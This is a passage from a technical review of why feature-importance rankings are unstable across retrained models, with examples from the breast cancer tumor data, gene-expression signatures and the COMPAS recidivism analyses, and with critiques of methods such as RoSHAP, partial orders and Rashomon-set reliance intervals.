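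For worst perimeter and worst area, the average scores were 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. The paper reports that 50 were enough, since the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and to zero for averages of 50. But there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 used all of them and no flip was possible. At that difference, $Z$ for the 50 models is about 1.1, which is a tie under the paper's test. A new set of 50 would reverse the order about 14% of the time.

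The paper suggests estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from a pilot run of five models. For this pair, the pilot estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about 0.12, three times the difference. The pilot could easily make a handful of models look sufficient. It is safer to keep adding models and recalculating, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing.

A screen that takes less computation needs only one boosted model and compares how many of its trees use each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. An analyst therefore can't treat a ranking as reliable just because the screen flagged nothing.

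### Penalizing features that vary

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also refit the model many times, but they lower a feature's score if it varies. They train each model on a bootstrap sample, which draws cases from the data with replacement, and add up the feature's absolute SHAP values over the cases left out. The final score is

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

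where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the feature scores zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero scores and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its scores. A feature ranks high if models use it often, rely on it heavily and do so consistently.

On simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal, a single SHAP run placed four of the ten among its top 12 and gave the strongest a score of zero. RoSHAP placed eight in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or ten. Refitting is worth the extra computation for finding real signals among hundreds of noise features.

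The simulation had no near-duplicate features, and these would be a problem for RoSHAP. Suppose that in each refit one of two copies of a feature scores 1 and the other 0, with each scoring 1 half the time. Each copy has $P_0 = \tfrac12$, $m = 1$ and $s = \tfrac12$, which gives a RoSHAP score of 1. A single feature with the same information, a median score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would get 10. DASH would give ½ to each copy and 1 to the single feature, so the two copies together would get the same credit as the single feature. RoSHAP penalizes redundancy as if it were unreliability, and a researcher who kept only the top features could discard both copies.

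### Keeping only unanimous statements

Laberge and colleagues object to averaging explanations across models because it lets the majority outweigh the rest. Their evidence is a simulation with two symmetric features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which one accurate network out of five ranked the features in the opposite order from the others. Averaging the ranks hid this difference, as did averaging the scores. A standard measure of agreement between the rankings was 0.87 out of 1 for both features, which would reassure most readers.

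They instead choose a maximum error $\epsilon$ and keep the statement "$i$ is more important than $j$" only if it holds for every model with error at most $\epsilon$. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. In the simulation, all five networks rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above the irrelevant $x_4$. The partial order keeps those statements and leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ incomparable.

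Laberge and colleagues prove that every statement in a partial order also holds in the averaged rankings, so the method only removes the contested parts of an average. It is much stricter than the Z-test because it drops a pair if even one model disagrees, while the Z-test can accept a pair when a third of the models disagree.

The number of statements on which all the models agree depends on $\epsilon$. Raising it admits more models, which can remove statements but never add them. Retraining is also a poor way to find models that disagree, because 25 models from one procedure may all agree while an equally accurate model that the procedure rarely produces does not. For additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the whole Rashomon set.

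Their partial orders describe individual predictions, whereas DASH averages over a whole dataset. Explanations of individual predictions probably need extra caution. Caraker and colleagues argue that these explanations are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings, because averaging over cases smooths out some of the variation.

### Model noise and explainer noise

Two explanations can differ because the models differ or because SHAP sampled different data. The remedy depends on the cause, since reducing sampling noise by retraining takes a lot of computation.

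Caraker and colleagues measured the instability from retraining and from SHAP's sampling separately, using neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. Retraining made 87% of feature pairs unstable. Explaining one fixed network 20 times made 11% unstable when SHAP filled in missing features from 50 background cases, and 4% when it used 200. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining. The order of worst perimeter and worst area flipped in 40% of retrained networks and never because of sampling.

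Hwang and colleagues found that the balance can go the other way. They used separate seeds for the model and the explainer, changing one while holding the other fixed, with 100 background cases per explanation. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, repeating the explanation generally changed them more. A likely reason is that models trained on more data resemble each other more closely, while the explainer still had only 100 cases to work with. For one neural network trained on credit records, two explanations of the same prediction disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. (Their seeds didn't control all of SHAP's internal randomness, so the selection of background cases may not explain all of this.)

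Making an explainer more consistent doesn't necessarily make it better. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background cases with cluster centers, repeated explanations agreed much more closely, but the change also altered the quantity that SHAP was estimating. On the credit records, 78–90% of the explanations had a top three that differed from the top three based on the full training data by more than the study's benchmark for random variation.

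Different random choices in training also affect explanations by different amounts. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares sets of 100 neural networks. Within each set, the networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or which units were temporarily switched off during training. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' top features. The three sources differed less on images. An analyst who averages over networks with the same initial weights will probably underestimate how much explanations can vary.

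### When a tie hides a shortcut

Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers to treat the features in an unstable group as "interchangeable contributors". They add that an analyst selecting variables can choose any feature from the group, because the choice does not affect model quality. This is true only while the data keep coming from the same population.

Suppose a core feature $C$ and a spurious feature $S$ are symmetric in the training data. Each is a yes-or-no feature that matches the label in 90% of cases, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases, and they disagree in 18%. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so a model that uses both is right in at most 81% plus half of 18%, or 90%, of cases, the same as a model that uses only one.

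If half of the retrained models use $C$ and half use $S$, DASH reports a tie, as it would if both features were core. But in a new setting where $S$ is random, the models that use $C$ are still right 90% of the time, while those that use $S$ are right 50% of the time.

DASH doesn't change the deployed model, which is one of these two kinds. If it uses $S$, its own marginal Shapley values give $S$ all the credit, and an expert who knew that $S$ was spurious would see the danger at once. The averaged scores accurately summarize the training procedure, but they are misleading about the deployed model because they give half the credit to $C$, which it ignores.

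Caraker and colleagues partly anticipate this by advising people who debug a deployed model to report its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability. But they also describe the order within a tied group as unreliable because it would change if the model were retrained, even though that order determines whether the deployed model will fail.

The separate scores of the retrained models are more useful here than their average. The models would fall into two groups, one relying on $C$ and the other on $S$, and the analyst could test a model from each group on data from another environment.

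A partial order would leave $C$ and $S$ incomparable, so it couldn't identify the shortcut either. Laberge and colleagues suggest that practitioners use background knowledge to decide which of two incomparable features matters. If someone has that knowledge, this is better advice than calling the choice arbitrary.

### Conditional values and experiments

Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem. Caraker and colleagues prove that rankings based on them can also flip when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. In the model $0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.9, the average absolute score of $x_1$ is 2.3 times that of $x_2$ with marginal values and only about 1.1 times with conditional ones. But $x_1$ still ranks first, and swapping the weights puts $x_2$ first. The exception is exact copies, which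 always get equal conditional values.

Their experiments don't test this directly. They compared two modes of the SHAP software and found flip rates near 50% in both when the effects were equal. But the "interventional" mode computes marginal values, and they caution that the comparison isn't a definitive test of conditional values. It is also unclear how much the effects must differ before the ranking becomes stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, they found a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and no flips in another.

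Experiments on the features themselves can separate their effects, but the cost depends on how well the experimenter can isolate each one. Suppose a researcher changes $x_1$ to find out whether it or $x_2$ has the larger effect, and $x_2$ tends to move with it. If the correlation during the experiment is $r$, Caraker and colleagues show that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-r)^2}.$$

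The researcher needs 100 times as many trials at $r = 0.9$ as at $r = 0$, and 10,000 times as many at $r = 0.99$. An experiment that changes $x_1$ but not $x_2$ doesn't need the extra trials, however strongly the two were correlated in the original data. Giving the night shift good metal in factory B would be such an experiment, because it changes whether the parts crack without changing who makes them.

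## Breast cancer gene lists that barely overlap

In the Wisconsin tumor data, retraining a model could reverse the order of two correlated measurements. When the features are thousands of genes, using different patients can change most of the genes selected. Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured gene expression, or how active each gene is, in breast tumors to find a signature, a set of genes whose expression predicts whether the cancer will spread or return. Patients at low risk could then avoid chemotherapy.

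The best-known signature dates from 2002 and has 70 genes. Other teams soon found signatures that also predicted outcome but shared few of the same genes. A list of 456 genes and a list of 231 had only 17 in common. The teams had studied different patients with different equipment and statistics, any of which could have caused the mismatch. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues removed those differences in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005) by applying one method to one dataset.

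### How the list changes with the patients

"Outcome signature genes in breast cancer: is there a unique set?" reanalyzed the data behind the 70-gene signature, which covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. It ranked the genes by how strongly their expression correlated with staying free of metastasis for five years. The correlation was statistically significant for 1,234 genes, about 10% of which were probably false positives.

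Ein-Dor and colleagues then repeated the ranking on random subsets of 77 patients. Any two subsets shared at least 58 patients, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. To imitate separate groups of patients, they also drew samples with replacement, and the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists of 70 would share 0.8 genes, so the rankings did contain information, but most of each list still changed. (A sample drawn this way has only about 53 different patients, so 12.2 is a rough estimate of the overlap between two new groups of 77.)

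The rankings are unstable because many genes have similar correlations with outcome. With 77 patients, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, while the genes in the signature had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in about 36% of samples. When 70 genes are selected from more than 1,000, errors of this size can change much of the list.

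Ein-Dor and colleagues also found seven sets of 70 lower-ranked genes that predicted outcome as well as the top 70. One consisted of the genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated the search with 1,000 random splits of the patients into training and test sets, more than 70% of the splits produced at least one lower-ranked set that did as well as the top 70. However, each test set had only 19 patients. At that size, a measured error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so some of these sets may be noticeably worse than the top 70.

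### Few shared genes, similar predictions

Breast cancer signatures from many different studies also overlap little. *Integration of breast cancer gene signatures based on graph centrality* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) collected 94 signatures from 58 publications. Of the roughly 7,000 genes in them, 4,143 (58.6%) appeared in only one signature, 24 appeared in ten or more, and none appeared in more than 17.

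This count alone doesn't show that the genes are redundant. The signatures had from 4 to 3,260 genes and served different purposes, such as predicting recurrence or invasiveness. Microarrays, the chips that measure gene expression, also differ in which genes they cover. A gene's frequency doesn't show how much it matters, either. Wang and colleagues discarded every gene that appeared in only one signature, in case it was there by chance, which removed BRCA2, one of the best-known breast cancer genes.

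Comparing predictions gives better evidence than comparing accuracy, because two signatures that each classify 70% of patients correctly could still disagree on as many as 60% and so may not contain the same information. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 patients from eight studies that had used the same type of microarray. Lists of 100 genes derived from random samples of 100 patients overlapped by 1.3% on average, rising to 16.6% for samples of 600. Predictions agreed much more closely, even with small samples. Models trained on 100 patients agreed on 83.3% of new cases, and models trained on 500 agreed on 96.5%.

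The models trained on 500 patients still misclassified roughly 35% of cases. Since any two of them disagreed on only 3.5% of cases, about 33 of every 35 errors made by one model were also made by the other. Different genes thus gave the models much the same information. The agreement is somewhat inflated, because two samples of 500 from this pool share around 40% of their patients. The models also used every gene that passed a significance test instead of a fixed 100, so their gene lists may have overlapped more than the lists of 100 did.

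Published signatures agree less closely. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh, 2008) compared several on one group of patients and found a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Three signatures each rated all 36 patients with basal-like tumors, an aggressive subtype, as high-risk. But among the 91 patients with luminal A tumors, which have a better outlook, the 70-gene signature rated 22 as high-risk, a signature based on wound healing rated 57 and a 90-gene signature rated 2. For these patients, the choice of signature could determine whether a doctor recommends chemotherapy.

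### Different genes, the same processes

The signatures may agree because they measure the same biological processes through different genes. The 70-gene signature includes the gene for cyclin E1, while another includes the gene for the closely related cyclin E2. Shen and colleagues tested this idea with 661 modules, sets of genes that earlier publications had linked to a particular drug, gene or type of cell. A module was enriched in a signature if the signature contained more of the module's genes than expected by chance. The 70-gene and wound-healing signatures shared only two genes, but 142 modules were enriched in both.

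That number is less impressive than it looks because Shen and colleagues counted a module as enriched if its p-value was below 0.3, a very loose threshold for a single signature. If the tests were independent, about 60 of the 661 modules would pass for both signatures by chance. Some matches also had little support, such as an estrogen-signaling module that counted as shared although only one of the 70 genes belonged to it. But Shen and colleagues also compared the total with simulated signatures, which almost never shared as many modules, so the convergence is probably real even if many of the individual matches are not.

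Much of the correlation between genes in breast tumors comes from proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) measures proliferation with an index of 131 genes. These are the genes whose expression across 36 normal tissues most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene that is active when cells copy their DNA. In 295 breast tumors, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index. The more closely a published signature followed the index, the better it predicted survival ($R^2 = 0.9$ across 47 signatures).

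They then subtracted the part of each gene's expression that the index predicted. Most signatures lost nearly all their association with survival. When they shuffled the index among patients before subtracting it, the signatures kept their association, so the subtraction had not damaged the data. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the effect of proliferation, because many other genes correlate with proliferation.

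The genes are not equivalent in every patient, though. Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts outcome mainly in tumors with estrogen receptors. In tumors without them, immune genes provide information that proliferation genes do not.

### Random gene lists also predict outcome

If more than half of all genes correlate with proliferation, a list doesn't need a biological rationale to predict survival. Venet and colleagues tested three signatures unrelated to cancer, derived from the blood of people who had laughed after a meal, the brains of mice that had lost fights, and skin cells from different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with breast cancer survival, as were more than 90% of random lists with over 100 genes.

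Long random lists predict well because averaging cancels noise. Suppose each gene has a correlation of $r$ with proliferation and the rest of its variation is independent of the other genes. The average of $n$ such genes has a correlation with proliferation of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the correlation is 0.2 for one gene, 0.54 for ten and 0.90 for 100. Genes whose expression falls as proliferation rises can contribute too, because Venet and colleagues used a weighted combination that can reverse their sign.

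"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene lists of the same length. Only signatures that beat 95% of their random lists counted as better than chance, and 28 of the 47 did not. Eleven did worse than the median random list.

This undermines a common argument in cancer research, in which a team studies a mechanism in mice or cell cultures, derives a signature of it, shows that the signature predicts survival in patients, and concludes that the mechanism matters in human cancer. If most random lists would pass the same test, passing it is no evidence for the mechanism. Venet and colleagues compare the association with survival to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household. Both depend on national wealth, and giving people televisions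 would not make them live longer. The same caution applies to the modules that Shen and colleagues found, which could appear in many signatures because their genes follow proliferation. Venet and colleagues add that they have not shown that proliferation itself drives the disease.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had only modest associations with survival and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It adds that they accepted an association in either direction, whereas a biological hypothesis usually predicts a specific direction. These objections weaken the three examples but not the main result. In a second group of patients, at most 31% of the published signatures beat 95% of random lists, compared with 40% in the first.

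A signature can be useful to doctors without revealing a mechanism, as Venet and colleagues acknowledge. It can also predict better than most random sets of genes. In *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer*, Griffith, Pepin and colleagues (2013) developed a 17-gene signature to predict relapse within ten years. They measured its accuracy by how often a patient who relapses gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The signature's accuracy was 0.715, while random sets of 17 genes averaged 0.649 and only 2.2% of them matched the signature.

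### Substitutes for individual genes

Griffith and colleagues wanted a test that would run on cheap equipment, which can measure only a few genes and may fail on some of them. They therefore gave almost every gene in their signature a list of substitutes. They first trained a random forest on all 3,048 genes that passed their quality filters and took the 100 most important. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 20 groups of genes with similar expression, and the most important gene in each group became its representative. Excluding genes with technical problems left 17 representatives and 73 substitutes. The 17 genes were nearly as accurate as the full set, which scored 0.730.

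Clustering before attribution spares a reader 100 separate scores, many of them for the same information. But the groups depend on how many clusters the analyst requests. In the 17-gene signature, TOP2A represents its own group and TXNIP has no substitute. In an eight-gene version built from nearly the same candidates, TOP2A is a substitute for CCNB2 and TXNIP for RACGAP1. Clustering also compares the genes only with one another, not with the outcome. Household income and spending, for example, would end up in the same cluster, although together they determine saving and neither can replace the other. The accuracy figures are for the representatives, so they don't show how well the substitutes would perform. Griffith and colleagues recommend retraining the model when moving to new equipment.

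A stricter definition of a substitute uses Markov boundaries, which are minimal sets of features that contain all the information about the outcome. Statnikov and Aliferis, who study why there are so many different signatures, developed an algorithm to find all the Markov boundaries in a dataset. It finds one, removes some of its genes from the data and searches again. If the new set contains as much information about the outcome as the original, it is another Markov boundary.

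In the 17-gene signature, 15 genes have at least two substitutes each and one has a single substitute. If every substitute were perfect, there would be at least $3^{15} \times 2$ equivalent signatures, or about 29 million. If two teams each chose one of these at random, their signatures would be unlikely to share many genes, even if both teams had unlimited data.

It is hard to prove with real data that two feature sets contain the same information, because a small sample may not reveal the difference. The seven alternative lists that Ein-Dor and colleagues found are not Markov boundaries. They matched the original list's accuracy in a small test, but nobody had shown that adding the original 70 genes would not improve them. They were also not minimal, since many of the 70 genes in each list probably carry redundant information.

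### Giving a group one score

When hundreds of genes carry the same information, averaging over retrained models would give each of them a small score, and a reader could miss that the information matters at all. An alternative is to give the whole group one score. For Shapley values, this means treating the group as a single player whose members become known or missing together. The two identical columns, whose separate marginal scores were $a$ and $1-a$, get a group score of

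$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset) = a + (1-a) = 1$$

for every $a$. The models no longer disagree, and marginal and conditional values agree too. The separate scores also add up to 1, provided the analyst keeps their signs. With $a = 3$, the scores are 3 and −2, and adding their absolute values would give 5.

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a group score called BlockCIR, which requires only one pass through the data. Let $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ be the expression of gene $j$ in patient $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ the model's output for that patient, each measured from a typical value. The score for group $G$ is

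$$\text{CIR}(G) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in G} \tilde{x}_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_i}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in G} |\tilde{x}_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_i|}\right).$$

A group's score is 1 if every gene in the group always moves in the same direction as the output, 0 if they always move in opposite directions, and ½ if there is no overall tendency. If a group has only one gene, adding an exact copy doubles both sums, so the score doesn't change. In a larger group, the copied gene counts twice, which moves the group's score toward that gene's own score.

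But genes that move in opposite directions cancel each other out. If $x_2 = -x_1$, either gene determines the other, yet the numerator is zero and the group gets a score of ½, the same as a group of irrelevant genes. This would matter for breast cancer, where some genes become more active as the prognosis worsens and others become less active. An analyst would first have to reverse the sign of one of these two sets. The genes also need a common scale, or those with the largest numbers will dominate the score. Sengupta and colleagues used synthetic gene-expression data, and they caution that their scores describe associations, not causes.

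In *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics*, Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010) apply the idea earlier in the process, using the combined expression of predefined gene sets, instead of single genes, to predict prognosis. In every version, someone has to choose the groups, and a group score can't show whether its members are interchangeable.

### Masking members of a group

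*Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find such groups and then test them. The method calculates how much feature $i$ contributes when the model already has feature $j$. If $i$ adds nothing, it is redundant with respect to $j$. If $j$ also adds nothing given $i$, the two are mutually redundant. The paper's example is a film review containing "worst", "surprisingly" and "awful". "Worst" and "awful" are mutually redundant because the model needs only one of them to recognize a negative review. "Surprisingly" adds nothing once "worst" is present, but "worst" still matters when "surprisingly" is present.

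To test a group, they mask randomly chosen members until only one is left, checking the model's accuracy along the way. On image, text and tabular data, including the expression of 1,077 genes from a study of chronic lung disease, accuracy hardly changed. It changed more for groups found by methods that ignore the direction of redundancy.

A group can also pass this test because none of its members matter. In the image experiments of Masoomi and colleagues, many of the mutually redundant pixels were plain background. An analyst should therefore also mask the whole group, which should lower accuracy if the group matters.

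They also tested one-way redundancy. On the lung-disease data, masking the redundant genes left an accuracy of 99.5%, while masking the others reduced it to 62.7%. But the redundant genes were only 1.5% of the total, so the first test removed almost nothing and the second removed almost everything. Their result for handwritten digits is much stronger, because masking the redundant 78% of the image did not affect accuracy, while masking the other 22% reduced it to 13.4%.

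Whether two features count as redundant also depends on what replaces a masked feature. When the two identical columns are the only features, the contribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $\tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]$. If the missing column is set to its mean of 0, this equals $a/2$, and the contribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $(1-a)/2$. These can't both be zero, so two exact copies never count as mutually redundant. If the missing column is filled in from the known one, both contributions are zero for every $a$. Masking with a fixed value tests whether a particular trained model can do without a feature, while retraining tests whether the data contain a substitute.

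### Interchangeable for prognosis but not for treatment

Genes that pass all these tests may still differ in what happens when a drug blocks them. Some breast tumors have extra copies of a stretch of chromosome 17 that contains several genes. These tumors have high levels of both ERBB2 and GRB7 (Bhanot, 2006). ERBB2 encodes HER2, a protein that promotes growth and is the target of the drug trastuzumab. Griffith and colleagues identified HER2-positive tumors by combining the expression of ERBB2, GRB7 and two other genes from the same region, STARD3 and PGAP3. High STARD3 is therefore a good sign that a tumor also has high ERBB2, but a drug that blocked only STARD3 would leave HER2 active.

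In a simplified version, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two genes that are both 1 when the region has extra copies and both 0 otherwise. Suppose only $x_1$ makes the tumor grow, so that growth is $Y = x_1$. As predictors, the genes are identical:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1 = 0] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_2 = 0] = 0.$$

In a patient with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, blocking the first gene, $do(x_1 = 0)$, reduces growth to 0, while blocking the second, $do(x_2 = 0)$, leaves it at 1. Researchers cannot tell from records of untreated patients which gene drives growth, because the two always have the same value. They can find out by switching off each gene separately in tumor cells, although a drug that works in cells may still fail in patients.

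Blocking a protein may also stop a tumor's growth even if that protein doesn't predict patients' outcomes. If growth requires two proteins but only one varies between patients, only that one predicts outcome, though blocking either would stop growth. And if two related proteins can do the same job, as cyclins E1 and E2 might, blocking one may have no effect because the other can still do it.

Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded from their unstable lists that the 70 genes may predict well but should not be the main candidates for new drugs. They argued that those candidates should come from the much longer list of genes related to survival. For example, IL-6 helps tumor cells survive by preventing cell death, but it came 502nd in the ranking that produced the 70-gene signature.

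## Recidivism prediction: race, age and prior convictions

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed the scores and later records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, and race still had an effect after the model accounted for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depends on race or on proxies for it, meaning features correlated with race.

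Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, object that another model might have fitted the scores just as well without race. In their hypothetical example of predicting reoffending, people who have committed crimes before are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but courts are more likely to convict those who are young or black. Race, age and prior convictions then all carry information about past crimes, so an accurate model could rely mainly on any one of them.

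### The range of reliance across good models

Fisher and colleagues therefore study all the good models, called the Rashomon set, together. They measure a model's reliance on a feature with the permutation ratio, which is the error after scrambling the feature's values divided by the original error. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest value of this ratio over the Rashomon set.

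A lower bound of 1 for each of two features doesn't mean that a model can do without both. In the example of the two identical columns, suppose the outcome is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. A model with weight $a$ on the first column and $1-a$ on the second has an error of 1, which rises to $1 + 2a^2$ after scrambling the first column. If the weights must lie between 0 and 1, reliance on either column alone ranges from 1 to 3, but reliance on both columns, scrambled together, is always 3.

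Fisher and colleagues applied this to 3,373 of the Broward County defendants. Their models predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not reoffending itself. They grouped the features into "inadmissible" ones (race and sex) and "admissible" ones (age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony). The models were kernel regressions, which predict a defendant's score from the scores of similar defendants. They counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% higher than a reference model's.

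| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Relative error after retraining without them | 0.94 | 1.87 |

The lower bound of 1.00 means at least one good model does not rely on race and sex. The upper bound of 1.56 means scrambling them raises the error of a good model by at most 56%. Retraining without them doesn't give this limit, because it shows only that one replacement model does well. For the other three features, the lower bound of 1.77 means every good model relies on the group, though not necessarily on each feature in it. The upper bound of 3.61 is less informative because it is the highest value for any model in the class, good or bad. COMPAS might therefore rely on these features more than any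 model in the class does.

These intervals apply to COMPAS only if some good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. Nobody outside the company can check this assumption. Even if it holds, the intervals leave out any influence of race through prior offenses, because scrambling race does not change prior offenses.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among people who match on all the others. This measures the information that only that feature supplies and avoids impossible combinations of features. But it could show no reliance on race for a model that uses race. If race predicted the score only through its correlation with prior offenses, a model that used race and ignored prior offenses would have a conditional reliance of exactly 1.

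### Sampling error and missing variables

The Rashomon set can change a great deal with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from one simulated dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees ranged from ten to more than 10,000. The researchers measured reliance on a feature as a difference in error, so 0 means no reliance. For one feature, reliance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so an analyst would have called the feature dispensable or essential depending on the sample.

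Their remedy is to average over the samples. In each of $B$ bootstrap samples, they find the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}_b$ and calculate the share of its models whose reliance on feature $j$, written $\phi_j(f)$, is at most $k$:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}.$$

For race, the value at $k = 0$ would be the average share of good models that do not benefit from using race. With 738 samples, the estimate at any given $k$ is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence. In simulations, ranges from this method contained the true importance about 95% of the time, while each alternative almost always missed it for at least one feature.

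However, a feature can be important in a high share of good models without being necessary. In a study of HIV-infected cells, Donnelly and colleagues found that the gene LINC00486 had positive importance with a probability of 78.4%, which they describe as strong evidence that good models need it. But the interval for model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so the analysis does not show that good models need the gene.

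A separate problem is that the Florida records might lack a variable, such as employment, that would change how much the recorded features matter. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called UNIVERSE for this case. Suppose employment is the only missing variable. Then the ideal models for employed and unemployed defendants each use only recorded features. If both models predict tolerably well for the whole population, both belong to a sufficiently large Rashomon set of models built from the recorded features.

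The analyst has to supply two numbers. One is the highest error that any of these group-specific models could have on the whole population, which determines the size of the Rashomon set. The other, $\tau_j$, limits how much the importance of feature $j$ to such a model can differ between its own group and everyone else. With $\alpha$ as an allowance for sampling error, the interval is

$$\Bigl[\min_f \phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \max_f \phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\Bigr].$$

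Donnelly and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including COMPAS records for 6,907 people. They split each dataset in half, replaced the outcomes in each half with the predictions of a different decision tree, and hid which half each person came from. The intervals contained the true importance more often than the 80% target. But the researchers gave the method the correct values of both numbers, which an analyst would have to guess in practice.

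The bounds depend on the analyst's guesses. In a credit dataset, every good model relied on an external risk score, and the best model was 71% accurate. If the analyst allowed for group-specific models with an accuracy of only 68%, the lower bound fell to zero, even with $\tau_j = 0$. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the risk score, but the bound shows only that the data cannot rule this out. For race and sex in Florida, the lower bound already allows no reliance, so missing variables could only raise the upper bound. The claim that every good model needs age, prior convictions and the felony charge is more vulnerable to missing variables.

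### How reliance on race trades against prior convictions

Unlike separate intervals, a variable importance cloud shows which combinations of reliance are possible. Dong and Rudin plot each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on every feature, and the cloud is the set of these points. Two-dimensional views of the cloud show how reliance on one feature changes with reliance on another. Where the cloud's edge slopes downward, a model at the limit of acceptable error can rely less on one feature only by relying more on the other.

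For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, scrambling feature $j$ raises the squared error by

$$2\beta_j \operatorname{Cov}\Bigl(X_j,\ Y - \sum_{i \ne j}\beta_i X_i\Bigr).$$

A feature matters less when correlated features already explain the same part of the outcome. Dong and Rudin plot an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.4 and 0.5, respectively, with the outcome. All three variables have variance 1. The best model has coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4, an error of 0.72, and reliances of 0.08 and 0.32. Dropping the first feature and refitting raises the error to 0.75, still within 5% of the best, and raises reliance on the second feature to 0.50. Dropping the second feature instead raises the error to 0.84, which exceeds the 5% limit.

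Dong and Rudin then used all 7,214 Broward County records to predict reoffending within two years. They reduced each feature to yes or no, such as whether the defendant had any prior crime. Among good logistic regressions, reliance on priors reached about 1.13, while reliance on race and on age each reached about 1.05. Some good models ignored race. The models that relied most on race had a reliance on priors of only 1.025 to 1.075, and those that relied most on priors relied less on race. Priors and age did not substitute for each other in this way. Among decision trees, race and priors again substituted for each other.

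This result does not directly answer ProPublica, whose model predicted COMPAS scores, not reoffending. Fisher and colleagues' lower bound of 1.00 is more relevant because it concerns a COMPAS score. The sizes of the ratios also cannot be compared between the two studies. Much of what leads people to reoffend is absent from court records, so even the best model of reoffending has a large error, and dividing by that error keeps the ratio close to 1.

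Accuracy is little help in choosing among the good models. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) examined 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions on the same records and found no simple relationship between a model's performance and its reliance on any feature. Researchers also usually cannot examine every good model. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten binary features allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees of depth four. Researchers who find a good model without race in a sample know that such a model exists, but they cannot rule out good models that rely on race more heavily than any in the sample.

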